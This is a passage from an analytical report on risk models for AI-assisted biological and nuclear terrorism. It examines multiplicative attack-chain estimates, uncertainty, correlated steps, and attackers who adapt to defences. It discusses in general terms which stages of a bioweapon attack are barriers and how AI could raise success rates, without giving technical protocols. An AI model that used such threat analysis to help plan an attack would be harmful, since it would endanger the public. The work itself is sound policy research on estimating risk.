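For escalation he multiplies 40%, 50% and 80%, which gives 16%, and rounds this to about 20%, with a 90% credible interval of 10 to 40%. The factor has to cover both whether a known virus could cause an epidemic and whether the attacker chooses one that could. Experts disagree about the first question, partly because many people may already be immune to some of the candidates. He found no earlier public estimate. The rounding slightly raises the yearly chance of an epidemic in the hand calculation,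 from 0.14% to 0.17%.

### Whether these steps are the main barrier

Most of the experts Righetti interviewed thought the operational tasks were much easier than the laboratory work. They agreed more about this than about how hard the laboratory work is. Suppliers don't tightly control most equipment, and the authorities have limited means of finding an illegal laboratory. One in Reedley, California, was discovered because of a breach of building regulations. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2009 that "a determined adversary cannot be prevented from obtaining very dangerous biological materials".

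The opposite case rests on attackers' track records. Only about one in five individuals who sought biological agents obtained them, and Aum Shinrikyo failed despite its money. Research on lone attackers finds that many are incompetent and make operational mistakes. Peppin and colleagues also count equipment and materials among the barriers. IFP and its partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points at which someone could interrupt an attack, and found none as promising.

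These positions conflict less than they seem to. Some past failures involved people who lacked laboratory skill, so the record doesn't show that capable people would fail at the same rate. IFP's claim is about where new safeguards would help most, not where attackers fail today. Several of Righetti's interviewees rejected the idea of a single main barrier and described layers of defence, none of which would stop every attempt.

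His estimates fit the view of experts who think the laboratory work is harder, since in every group he expects a larger share of people to pass the operational stage than the laboratory stage. AI can therefore raise the risk only to a limited extent by helping with operations alone. If every capable person succeeded at the operational tasks, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the hand calculation would double, from 0.17% to 0.34%, whereas perfect laboratory success for STEM graduates alone would multiply it by more than 20. But a safeguard that stopped nearly everyone at the operational stage would remove nearly all of the modelled risk, however much AI improved people's laboratory skills.

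## How the estimate at each step drives the result

Doubling any factor in a product doubles the result, but some estimates could be much further off than others. Righetti's figure of 67% for biology PhDs' operational success can be too low by a factor of 1.5 at most, because a share can't exceed 100%. His own range implies that his figure for how many of them try each year could be too low by a factor of ten. When two analysts multiply the same steps and get very different results, the difference most likely comes from the factors with the widest ranges.

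### Which ranges matter most

Logarithms make it possible to measure how much each step's estimate contributes to the uncertainty in the result. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the factors are independent, the variances of those logarithms (a measure of their spread) also add up, so each factor accounts for a specific share of the total variance.

Suppose that each factor follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A 90% credible interval from *a* to *b* then implies a standard deviation of

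σ = ln(*b*/*a*) / 3.29

because the middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. A factor's share of the variance is its σ² divided by the sum of σ² for all the factors. On a logarithmic scale, a 100-fold range is twice as wide as a tenfold range, so after squaring it contributes four times as much variance.

The table applies this to Righetti's ranges. The shares are a hand calculation and don't come from his report.

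| Factor | PhDs: width of range | PhDs: share of variance | STEM graduates: width of range | STEM graduates: share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10-fold | 10% | 4-fold | 3% |
| Laboratory success | 10-fold | 10% | 40-fold | 23% |
| Radicalisation | 100-fold | 39% | 100-fold | 35% |
| Escalation | 4-fold | 3% | 4-fold | 3% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100-fold | 39% | 100-fold | 35% |

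The table leaves out operational success because the range for PhDs reaches 100% and a log-normal curve would extend above that. If included, it would account for less than 2% of the variance for PhDs and about 6% for STEM graduates.

The radicalisation rate and deaths per epidemic together account for more than three-quarters of the uncertainty in the estimate for PhDs. Righetti likewise attributes the wide intervals in his simulation to PhDs' radicalisation rate and the possibility of extremely severe epidemics. The yearly chance of an epidemic doesn't depend on deaths per epidemic, so radicalisation alone accounts for about 63% of its variance.

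When all five factors are combined, the 90% range for the deaths that PhDs might cause is about 1,650-fold. A perfect trial that revealed their exact rate of laboratory success would shrink the range only to about 1,150-fold, while knowing their exact rate of attempts would shrink it to about 330-fold. But Righetti expects the rate of attempts to be harder to determine than the other factors, although government agencies with private information may have more options. Laboratory trials would narrow the range more for STEM graduates, whose laboratory success is much less certain.

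These shares depend on the ranges, which are judgements. The small number of known attempts by PhDs, for example, suggests that the top of their radicalisation range, three per million a year, may be too high. Lowering it to one per million would cut radicalisation's share from 39% to 27% and the combined range from 1,650-fold to about 880-fold. The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent. If people who are better in the laboratory are also more likely to try, the errors in those two factors may go in the same direction, which would widen the combined range.

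### When two estimates rise together

Righetti also ran his simulation with different values for STEM graduates, leaving the other groups unchanged. The last column of the table shows the same calculation done by hand.

| STEM graduates | Expected deaths a year (simulation) | Expected epidemics a year (by hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,000 | 0.0017 |
| Laboratory success raised to 10% | under 10,000 | 0.0053 |
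| Radicalisation raised to 1 per million | under 33,000 | 0.015 |
| Both | over 100,000 | 0.13 |

Raising the graduates' chance of laboratory success from 1% to 10% multiplies their contribution by ten but only triples the total, because they account for 23% of the baseline and the other contributions don't change. Within each group, a proportional change in any factor changes that group's contribution by the same proportion, but the effect on the total depends on the group's share of the risk.

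The two changes together multiply the graduates' contribution by 333 and the total by about 77. Righetti warns that a risk estimate may be far too low if it ignores such interactions. But his most extreme case assumes a rate of one attempt per million, which is more than three times the top of his own range for STEM graduates and would mean about 20 attempts a year by that group alone.

The same interaction is milder in Scenario A. The hand calculation gives a yearly chance of 1.4%, which assumes that attempts by people without PhDs double. The chance would be about 0.8% if their rate of attempts stayed the same, 1.9% if it tripled, and 5.9% if it rose tenfold. Nobody has measured how strongly better odds of success would affect people's willingness to try, so it is hard to rule out any of these.

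The result also depends on the starting rate. If Righetti derived his rate for STEM graduates from the assassination figure that his main text misstates, the correct rate would be about 0.005 per million, not 0.03. That correction would lower the baseline only slightly, from 0.17% to 0.14%, but it would cut the Scenario A estimate by more than half, from 1.4% to 0.65%, because Scenario A assumes a future in which STEM graduates are far more capable.

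If Righetti kept the PhD rate at ten times the STEM rate, the correction would lower both rates. The baseline would then fall to about 0.04% and Scenario A to about 0.45%.

### How reviewers' ranges widen

Comparing different people's estimates shows whether one author's ranges are wide enough. Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review his draft and give their own 5th and 95th percentiles for each factor. For several factors, some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap, so one reviewer considered every value in another's range very unlikely.

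The medians were much closer to Righetti's numbers. The median superforecaster put the radicalisation rate for STEM graduates at 0.01 to 1 per million, about three times as high as he did. For people without a STEM degree, the median expert expected 5.5 to 40% to succeed operationally, compared with his 10 to 70%. Both groups of reviewers thought the chance of escalation depends on who releases the virus, whereas he uses the same value for everyone. The reviewers had read his reasoning before they answered, which probably pulled their ranges towards his.

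Their uncertainty grew as they moved along the chain. The ranges below are the experts' median answers for the baseline, without future AI.

| Quantity | Experts' 90% range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack | 20,000 to 238,000 | 12-fold |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.01% to 1% | 100-fold |
| Expected deaths a year | 58 to 237,000 | about 4,000-fold |

Righetti says that, overall, the experts' ranges span one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths. By the same logarithmic arithmetic as before, about 70% of the variance in the experts' estimate of deaths comes from the last step, from the chance of an epidemic to the number of deaths it causes. This figure is rough because each end of a range is the median of separate answers.

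A policymaker who sets a limit on risk has to choose which of these quantities to limit. Experts would agree most easily on whether AI had pushed the number of people capable of an attack past a limit, but that number is a poor measure of harm. Expected deaths measure harm directly, but experts' estimates could differ by a factor of thousands, so they might disagree about whether a model had crossed the limit.

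### Why the average exceeds the middle estimate

Wide ranges also raise the mean. If a factor is equally likely to be a tenth of its central estimate, exactly right, or ten times as high, its median is 1 times the central estimate, but its mean is (0.1 + 1 + 10) / 3, or 3.7 times. Multiplying two such independent factors leaves the median at 1 but raises the mean to 13.7. This happens because high values can be far above the central estimate, while low values can't fall below zero.

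For a log-normal distribution, the relationship is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

If the 90% interval spans a factor of 100, σ is 1.4 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median. The ratio of mean to median is 1.3 for a tenfold interval and about 9 for a 1,000-fold one. An analyst who becomes less certain about a factor but keeps the same median will therefore report a higher mean risk.

The mean is usually the right figure for a decision. If an analyst thinks the yearly chance of an attack is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the chance of an attack next year is 0.55%. The geometric midpoint, 0.32%, would understate it. A public body deciding how much to spend on prevention should account for the possibility that the risk is near the top of the range.

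However, the mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution with the least evidence. The highest 5% of outcomes contribute about 40% of the mean with a 100-fold interval and about two-thirds with a 1,000-fold interval. Two analysts could agree on the median and both ends of the 90% interval but report very different means because they assume different shapes for the tail beyond it. Reporting both the median and the mean, with the assumed distribution, at least lets readers see where the difference comes from.

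### Small errors in many steps

Some models use many more steps than six broad factors. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes an automatic method that breaks a language model's instructions for making a weapon into individual steps. To estimate each step's probability, the method finds the 20 most similar items in a set of past results and takes their average success rate. It then multiplies the probabilities and weights the product by the average casualties in past attacks with that type of weapon.

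They describe the method as robust because deviations of about 10% in the step probabilities change the final score by only about 1%. Their derivation compares steps that have different probabilities with the same number of steps at their average probability. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the largest part of the error cancels by construction. The derivation therefore doesn't show that someone could misjudge every step by 10% and still get nearly the right answer.

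Even for that question, 1% is too optimistic for a long chain, because the derivation refers to the combined size of all the deviations, which grows with the number of steps. If five steps have a probability of 0.55 and five have 0.45, using 0.5 for all ten overstates the product by about 5%.

Estimation errors behave differently because nothing forces them to sum to zero. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel, but if the same bias affects every step, they compound. The table shows the effect of a 10% error per step in each case.

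| Steps | Replacing varied probabilities with their true average | Independent errors (typical size) | Every step 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 22% | 61% |
| 10 | 5% | 32% | 159% |
| 20 | 10% | 45% | 573% |

The probabilities quite likely share a bias, because they all come from a single dataset of exam-style questions on which a correct answer counts as success. If answering a question is generally easier than carrying out the work, the estimate for every step will be too high. The estimates could also be too low, since a person might notice and correct a mistake that the method counts as fatal.

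Kim and Potluri's comparison shows how large the errors can be. They used the method on instructions from an open-weight model with reduced safeguards. For a biological weapon, it gave a 1.18% chance of success, while two annotators with PhD-level training put the chance at 16.5%, 14 times as high. In a ten-step chain, an error of about 30% in the same direction at every step would be enough to produce that gap. For a chemical weapon, the figures were much closer, at 0.82% and 0.5%. Two cases, one with estimates that differ by a factor of 14, are weak support for a claim of 1% accuracy, though Kim and Potluri regard the comparison as indirect support for the method. In their limitations section, they more reasonably call the score an order-of-magnitude estimate.

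The other factors in the score probably matter more than the step probabilities. The chemical weapon scores 18.94 expected casualties per incident and the biological weapon 0.58, although the chemical attack's estimated probability of success is lower. The chemical score is higher only because the method uses an average of 2,315 casualties per chemical event and about 50 per biological event. The chemical average is based on five events, and most of the casualties were injuries rather than deaths.

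To get a yearly total, Kim and Potluri multiply by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, which gives 568 casualties for the chemical weapon. This assumes that 30 people a year would attempt that one kind of attack in one country. Righetti's rates imply between two and three serious attempts a year worldwide, although for a different kind of weapon. Replacing 30 with a more realistic number could easily change the yearly total by more than any plausible error in a single step would.

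### Nuclear terrorism: one in a million or 29% a decade

Nuclear terrorism is the best-known example of how far two such estimates can diverge. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) argues that practical and organisational difficulties make a terrorist group's chance of success "vanishingly small". He draws on work by Michael Levi, which Kwok summarises as a sequence of 20 steps that must all succeed. Completing all 20 could be nearly impossible even if each step is possible.

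A group with a one-in-two chance of overcoming each of 20 barriers has about a one-in-a-million chance of overcoming them all. If the chance at each barrier is one in three, the overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion. Many people would struggle to say which of these two estimates fits a difficult task, yet the choice changes the result by a factor of more than 3,000.

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, gets a very different result from a shorter chain. His numerical example has two capable groups, each with a 30% chance a year of trying to acquire a weapon or the material for one, so there are 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt can follow one of four routes, which have success rates of 5 to 30% and a weighted average of 20%. A group that succeeds then has a 40% chance of turning what it acquired into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and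 detonating it. The chance per attempt is therefore

0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6%

At 0.6 attempts a year, this gives a risk of 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance instead, the ten-year risk would be about six in a million, roughly 50,000 times lower.

The judgements about single steps differ much less. To get Bunn's 5.6% from 20 barriers, a group would need an average chance of about 87% at each one. So a disagreement over whether a typical barrier stops half of attempts or about one in eight can separate a negligible risk from a serious one. Neither figure comes from data on terrorist nuclear attacks, since there have been none. Someone generally sceptical of terrorists' abilities would tend to give them a low chance at every barrier, and that shared bias compounds when the chances are multiplied.

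Bunn offers his numbers as one plausible set and invites readers to use their own. He counts three to six known acquisition attempts over the previous 15 years, which would imply a 10 to 20% chance per group each year, but he uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using 10 to 20% instead would lower the ten-year risk from 29% to between 11 and 21%. Keeping the 30% but halving both the success rates for acquisition and the chance of building a working bomb would lower the risk from 29% to 8%.

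The proportional rule also reveals a mistake in one of Bunn's policy examples. He calculates that a counterterrorism programme which removed 20% of the groups, and cut the others' chance of success by 40%, would reduce the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. But 0.8 × 0.6 is 0.48, so the risk should roughly halve, and redoing the calculation gives 15%. Bunn starts from the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance per attempt, so he counts the attempt rate twice. The programme would still be valuable, but less so than he claims.

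### Conclusions that survive the uncertainty

Because the inputs are so uncertain, the most useful results don't depend on their exact values. A literature review by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a US research laboratory, quotes advice to look for insights that are "general and not very sensitive to particular parameter values". Bunn's case for spending on prevention partly meets this standard. Even if the risk were only 1% over ten years, his assumed cost of $4 trillion per attack would imply an expected loss of $4 billion a year, which is still enough to justify substantial prevention if one accepts the $4 trillion. Someone who believed Mueller's account of the barriers would have to assume a far larger cost to reach the same conclusion.

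Ratios can also be more reliable than totals. In Righetti's model, dividing the risk with AI by the risk without it cancels every factor that AI leaves unchanged, as long as the factor is the same for all three groups. If epidemics would kill a tenth as many people as Righetti assumes, both risks would fall by 90% and their ratio would stay the same. The large uncertainty about deaths therefore doesn't affect an estimate of how many times AI would multiply the risk in Scenario A, where the severity of an epidemic doesn't change.

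In the hand calculations that use Righetti's original rates or the corrected ones, the baseline ranges from 0.04% to 0.17% a year. Scenario A ranges from 0.45% to 1.4% with those rates either doubled in response to AI, as he assumes, or in one case left unchanged. In each calculation, Scenario A is about five to eleven times the baseline. That multiple depends on his assumption that AI would raise STEM graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, and on motivation not rising much more than twofold. If the rate of attempts rose tenfold among people without PhDs, the multiple would be about 34. Any such calculation varies only the numbers within one model, and Bunn notes that different model structures typically introduce much more uncertainty than parameter values do.

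## When success at one step makes the next more likely

The chain rule uses probabilities for people who have already passed the earlier steps, but surveys and databases usually describe everyone who might try. People who pass a hard step tend to be more capable than those who fail it, so they will probably do better than average at the next step too. An analyst who multiplies population averages therefore gets a result that is too low.

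### How the mix of attackers changes

Suppose that an attack has four steps and that there are two kinds of attacker. One in ten is skilled and has a 50% chance of passing each step, while the rest have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 14%, and multiplying four of those averages gives 0.04%. To get the true rate, the analyst has to multiply within each group first and then combine the groups:

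0.1 × 0.5⁴ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.63%

That is about 16 times higher. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Step | Skilled share of those who reach it | Their chance of passing | Share who have passed every step so far | Same share from multiplying averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 24% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 74% | 39% | 1.3% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 93% | 47% | 0.63% | 0.04% |

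In this example, the chance of passing rises from 14% at the first step to 47% at the last because the unskilled attackers drop out faster, even though no individual attacker becomes more skilled. These figures are the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires.

The same arithmetic applies to a single attacker whose skill is unknown. If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the attacker is skilled, the probability of success is again 0.63%.

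The error grows quickly with the number of steps. Multiplying averages underestimates the overall chance by a factor of 1.7 for two steps, 5 for three and more than 200 for six. This is a serious problem for the 20-barrier argument about nuclear terrorism, in which a one-in-two chance at each barrier gives a one-in-a-million chance of overall success. If one group in ten had a 90% chance at each barrier and the others had just under 46%, the average would still be one in two, but the overall chance would be 1.2%, nearly 13,000 times higher than multiplying the averages gives. A sceptic can still argue that no group is that capable, but the average chance per barrier isn't evidence of that.

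Dependence between steps also changes how much AI help with one step raises the risk. Suppose that AI let everyone in the four-step example pass the first step. The average success rate at that step would rise from 14% to 100%, so multiplying averages would give a sevenfold increase in risk. The true rate of completing all four steps would only about double, from 0.63% to 1.34%, because most of the people who newly passed the first step would fail a later one. Multiplying averages can therefore understate the risk and also exaggerate the effect of help with a single step.

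### How large the error can be

Whatever the dependence, the probability of passing every step can't exceed the probability of passing the hardest one. It also has a minimum, although this is often zero. For *n* steps with average probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest *p*

The upper limit applies when the people who pass the hardest step also pass all the others. With four steps at 14% each, the true rate of passing all four could be anywhere from zero to 14%, and the upper limit is more than 360 times the result of multiplying the averages. For Righetti's four operational tasks, each with a 70% chance of success, assuming independence gives 24%, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 70%.

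These limits are wide, but the upper one is useful because it can be calculated without knowing how the steps are related. If 1% of STEM graduates could succeed in the laboratory, then at most 1% could succeed at both the laboratory and operational steps. Righetti puts operational success for novices in general at about 20%, so if the two steps were independent, 0.2% would succeed at both. Correlation between these steps can therefore raise the estimate at most fivefold.

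### Adjusting the next step by judgement

Several experts and superforecasters who read a draft of Righetti's report pointed out that laboratory and operational success are probably correlated. He responded by estimating the share of people who would succeed operationally given that they had succeeded in the laboratory. This is the right quantity to estimate, but none of his evidence measures it directly. The forecasting survey, for example, asked how likely a STEM graduate would be to obtain the necessary DNA, without specifying that the graduate had proven laboratory skill, so Righetti treats the answers as a lower bound.

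He then uses his judgement to raise the estimate for novices from about 20%. His report gives the new figure as 26%, 33% or 50% in different places, so the correction could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 2.5-fold. He leaves out a formal correlation parameter to keep the model transparent and easy to change.

To see what these corrections imply, suppose that 2% of STEM graduates are talented and have a 40% chance of success in the laboratory, compared with 0.2% for the rest. The overall rate is then about 1%, as in Righetti's model, and 80% of those who succeed are talented. If talented people also have a 60% chance of operational success, 52% of those who succeed in the laboratory will also succeed operationally. If talented people have a 30% chance instead, the figure is 28%. The average chance of operational success for all graduates is 20% in both cases, so data on that average can't show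 whether 50% or 26% is the better estimate.

Righetti notes that the correction should be close to zero if laboratory success is mostly luck. Passing would then reveal little about a person. A trial could test this by having the same people attempt both laboratory and operational tasks, then comparing the operational results of people who passed the laboratory task with everyone else's. With a success rate of 1%, though, even a large trial would produce very few people to compare.

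The correction also has to change when AI makes the laboratory step easier. Suppose that in the invented population, AI raises laboratory success to 60% for talented people and 10% for everyone else, or 11% overall. Talented people would then make up only 11% of those who pass, and without AI help on operations, operational success among those who pass would fall from 52% to 24%. Righetti's AI scenarios keep this factor constant, which would require AI's help with operations to make up for the loss. That help would have to more than double operational success if 52% were the right starting point, but raise it by only about a third if 28% were right.

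### Estimating each skill tier separately

The other way to correct for this is to divide attackers into groups of similar ability and multiply the steps separately for each group. Righetti partly does this by dividing attackers by education. If he had treated his three groups as one population and multiplied its average rates of laboratory success, operational success and attempts, the hand calculation of the yearly chance of an epidemic would give 0.034% instead of 0.17%. The result would be five times lower because he estimates that biology PhDs are better than average at both kinds of task and more willing to try.

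Anterola and colleagues condition the probability of each stage in their biological attack chain on the attacker's tier and on success at earlier stages. The four tiers are novices with basic scientific training, semi-skilled people with roughly a master's degree, expert teams with laboratory access, and state programmes.

Six stages and four tiers require 24 conditional probabilities, and Anterola and colleagues give no values for any of them. They also say it is still contested whether experts' answers would capture the dependence between stages. An expert would have to estimate how many novices who had already completed three difficult stages would complete the fourth. An expert who pictured typical novices instead would give too low an estimate.

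Dividing attackers into tiers can leave much of the original error in place if people within a tier still differ in skill. Suppose that in the four-step example, an analyst can't observe skill and divides people by their qualifications instead. The top tier contains 20% of the attackers, of whom 40% are skilled. The bottom tier contains the other 80%, of whom 2.5% are skilled. Even though the top tier includes four-fifths of all skilled attackers, multiplying the average success rates within each tier and weighting the results by tier size gives 0.10%, about a sixth of the true 0.63%.

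Adding tiers would reduce this error, but each new tier needs its own probabilities and attempt rate. The attempt rate for the top tier matters most. If 5% of the attackers in the example were skilled instead of 10%, the true rate would fall by almost half. A model with accurate probabilities for every tier could still be badly wrong if its estimate of the number of highly capable attackers was wrong.

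### Persistence, money, AI and intent

Persistence may link the steps as much as skill does, because someone who keeps trying has more chances at every step. Most of STEM graduates' laboratory success would come from the few who keep going for a year, so those who reach the operational stage would be far more persistent than the average person who started. Righetti says that effort raises both laboratory and operational success, but he formally includes it only in the laboratory estimate. His adjustment to operational success therefore has to cover persistence as well as talent.

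Money can help with equipment, materials and repeated attempts. Righetti treats it as a requirement that people either meet or don't, and assumes that a larger share of PhDs than of other people meet it. This captures the link between education and wealth, but not that an attacker with $100,000 could replace whatever failed and start again more easily than one with just enough to begin.

AI can create dependence between steps that used to have little in common. Suppose half of attackers have full use of a capable model and a 40% chance of success at each of three steps, while the others have a 10% chance at each. Multiplying the average chance of 25% across the three steps gives 1.6%, but the true rate is 3.3%, because the same people benefit at every step. Almost all the successes come from attackers who have the model, so blocking all access would cut the rate to 0.1%. A safeguard on access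 could therefore reduce the risk by much more than its estimated effect on any one step suggests. Anterola and colleagues expect biological design tools and laboratory automation to weaken several barriers at once, which would make this kind of dependence more important.

AI could also weaken the dependence that comes from skill. Suppose it gave unskilled attackers in the four-step example the same 50% chance at each step as skilled ones. Multiplying averages would then give the correct success rate, because attackers would no longer differ, but that rate would be 6.25%, ten times the original.

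Intent can also depend on the chance of success. The 9/11 Commission, which Righetti cites, reported that al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of the plan to use several aircraft because of "its scale and complexity". People who think they are capable may be more willing to begin. Righetti accounts for this between groups by giving PhDs a higher attempt rate, but within each group he assumes capable people are no more likely to try than others. If capable STEM graduates were three times as likely to try as he assumes, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the hand calculation would rise from 0.17% to 0.25%. He suggests that future models link the two factors formally.

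### When success at one step makes another less likely

Dependence can also lower the risk. Capable people may be less willing to attack, for example because they have careers to lose. If skilled people in the four-step example were a tenth as likely as others to make an attempt, they would make up about 1% of attackers, and the chance of success per attempt would fall from 0.63% to 0.08%.

The direction of this effect is uncertain in real models. The hand calculation assumes that biology PhDs are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to attempt an attack. If they were equally likely, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 0.065%, and if they were a tenth as likely, it would be 0.054%.

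Long preparation can also help an attacker in the laboratory while giving the police more time to notice. The best available evidence on the size of this effect is Smith and colleagues' study of arrests, which found that more than a year passed between first preparations and arrest for 80% of lone attackers. If the risk of arrest were constant, about 95% would remain free after three months and 80% after a year.

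The median forecasts of a STEM graduate's chance of laboratory success are 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Multiplying each by the chance of avoiding arrest for that long gives about 0.8% and 5.6%. Continuing for a year would still make success about seven times as likely, and the police would have to catch roughly 95% of attackers each year to cancel that benefit. However, most of the attackers in that study were not running a laboratory, which might attract more attention than their preparations did. If AI cut a year's work to three months, attackers would also have less time in which to be arrested, but on these figures that is a small part of the benefit.

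Group size may create a stronger conflict between steps, because more members can bring more skills and money but also give the police more people to watch. In the same study, only 50% of terrorist groups lasted more than a year before an arrest. An estimate that combines a large team's chance of success in the laboratory with a lone attacker's chance of staying hidden would be too high.

The choice of weapon can have a similar effect. Righetti notes that attackers might prefer a virus that is easier to make over a more severe one. People who succeed in the laboratory could then be less likely to cause a very large epidemic. But he adds that an attacker trying to cause harm would avoid the mildest options, so the net effect on deaths is unclear.

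### Attackers who respond to defences

An analyst who knows about all these forms of dependence can in principle include them in a chain. A broader criticism is that attackers choose their actions after observing defences and doing their own research, so their behaviour doesn't have a fixed probability. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, examined a formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm. The formula is a conjunctive decomposition with very few steps.

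Suppose a building is unguarded on half of all days, someone attacks it on half of all days, and an attack succeeds only when there is no guard. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance of a successful attack on a given day. But an attacker who watches the building will come only when it is unguarded, so the true chance is 50%. If attackers came only on guarded days, it would be zero. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox argue that such correlations can reverse the order in which the formula ranks different risks.

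Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, apply the criticism to probabilistic methods developed for engineered systems. In one of their examples, an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high succeeds more often than one who acts at the first opportunity. If each day's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, an attacker who waits for at least 50% will succeed 75% of the time, and one who waits for at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time. The probability of success given an attempt therefore depends on the attacker's decision rule, which isn't in the formula.

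An estimate can also affect the behaviour it is meant to predict. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood and an attacker avoids the top two because he expects the strongest defences there, those two become the least likely. An attacker who instead trusts the experts and copies their first choice will make any ranking look correct, even a random one. Both cases assume that the attacker knows the ranking, so keeping it secret would help prevent them.

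Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem in their main example. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Without defences, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths it causes to 100,000, or partly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. Under a standard analysis, the attacker would choose plan B, so the defender should protect heavily against it. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. The table shows the expected deaths, calculated from their numbers.

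| What the attacker can find out | Heavy defence against B | Partial defence against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out may prefer the partial defence, which has a much lower worst case. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, which minimises the largest expected loss across all the possibilities that fit what the defender knows. But if the attacker can't learn anything useful, the partial defence leads to twice as many expected deaths.

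Their numbers don't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. They reason that an attacker who finds that neither plan will work won't attack. The chance of an attack does fall from 100% to 72%, but every attack then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can't do any research. Expected deaths are also higher, whichever of the two defences in the table the defender chooses. The risk can therefore rise while the number of attempts falls, if attackers have become better at judging when to try.

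The last example returns to differences in skill. Separating elite from ordinary attackers changes the comparison between two types of attack. In the invented records as a whole, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks did, which makes defending against A seem more urgent.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
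| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is about twice as likely as type A to succeed for both groups. Type A looks more dangerous only because elite attackers usually chose it. If better defences against A pushed attackers towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double. A defender could see this by estimating each skill tier separately, but only if they knew which attackers belonged to which tier.

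### How far the criticism reaches

Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic assessment in 2010. Brown and Cox quote them as considering expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and seeing "no fundamental difference" between conditional probabilities for terrorists and those for natural or engineered systems. In both cases, the probabilities reflect what the analyst currently knows. This position is reasonable in principle, since an analyst who doesn't know whether an attacker can research plan B can assign a probability to that and include it in the calculation.

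Brown and Cox accept that decision trees or game trees could represent an attacker's research, so the dispute is mainly about whether analysts know enough to fill them in. Ezell later objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that Brown and Cox, like the National Research Council, had overlooked this. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't consider information they don't have. Ezell also complained that small invented examples didn't show that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because showing that one method can fail doesn't show that another will do better in practice.

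Brown and Cox are also too dismissive of expert forecasts. They cite a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and say that experts' probabilities for political and military events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Righetti cites a 2017 paper by Tetlock and colleagues as evidence that forecasting shows promise even where there are no objective reference classes. Neither work can establish how well anyone forecasts mass-casualty biological attacks, because there are almost no outcomes to score forecasts against.

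The US National Academies, whose 2008 review found probability trees inadequate on their own, have supported parts of both positions. Their *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called the threat, vulnerability and consequence framework "philosophically suitable" for breaking down risk. But it described risk as a function of the three terms, which is a weaker claim than calling it their product and leaves room for correlations. The National Academies also cited Cox's work when warning that mistakes in using risk-analysis tools can invalidate the results.

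Cox's preferred alternative is a two-level model, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the best result. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, he and his colleagues considered such models a practical approach to terrorism risk. The models assume that attackers find and choose the best response, but many lone attackers fall well short of that, and Righetti's sources describe terrorists in general as often not very strategic. A model of a perfectly rational attacker could therefore overestimate the danger from a lone attacker, although it may be a better approximation for a state or a well-organised group. AI might bring lone attackers closer to the model by helping them compare plans.

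In AI risk models, adaptation matters most when someone uses the chain to estimate how much a safeguard would reduce risk. The calculation assumes that attackers will keep making the same attempts in the same way, so halving the chance of passing one step halves the risk. But some attackers may give up, which would reduce the risk further, and others may switch to a plan that avoids the safeguard, which would make it less effective. Adaptation is less of a problem for estimates of today's total risk, because they don't have to predict how attackers would react to a change. But these estimates still depend on past attempts and success rates, which already reflect attackers' choices about when and how to act.

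## Attack routes that a single chain leaves out

An attacker who can't get materials one way may get them another way, and one who can't make a virus may build a bomb instead. A chain with one probability per step can leave out both possibilities. It may then underestimate the total risk and overestimate how much a safeguard on one route would reduce it.

### Several routes through one stage

A stage is an OR-gate if any one of several routes is enough to complete it. The stage fails only if every route fails. When the routes succeed or fail independently, with probabilities *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, the chance of completing the stage is

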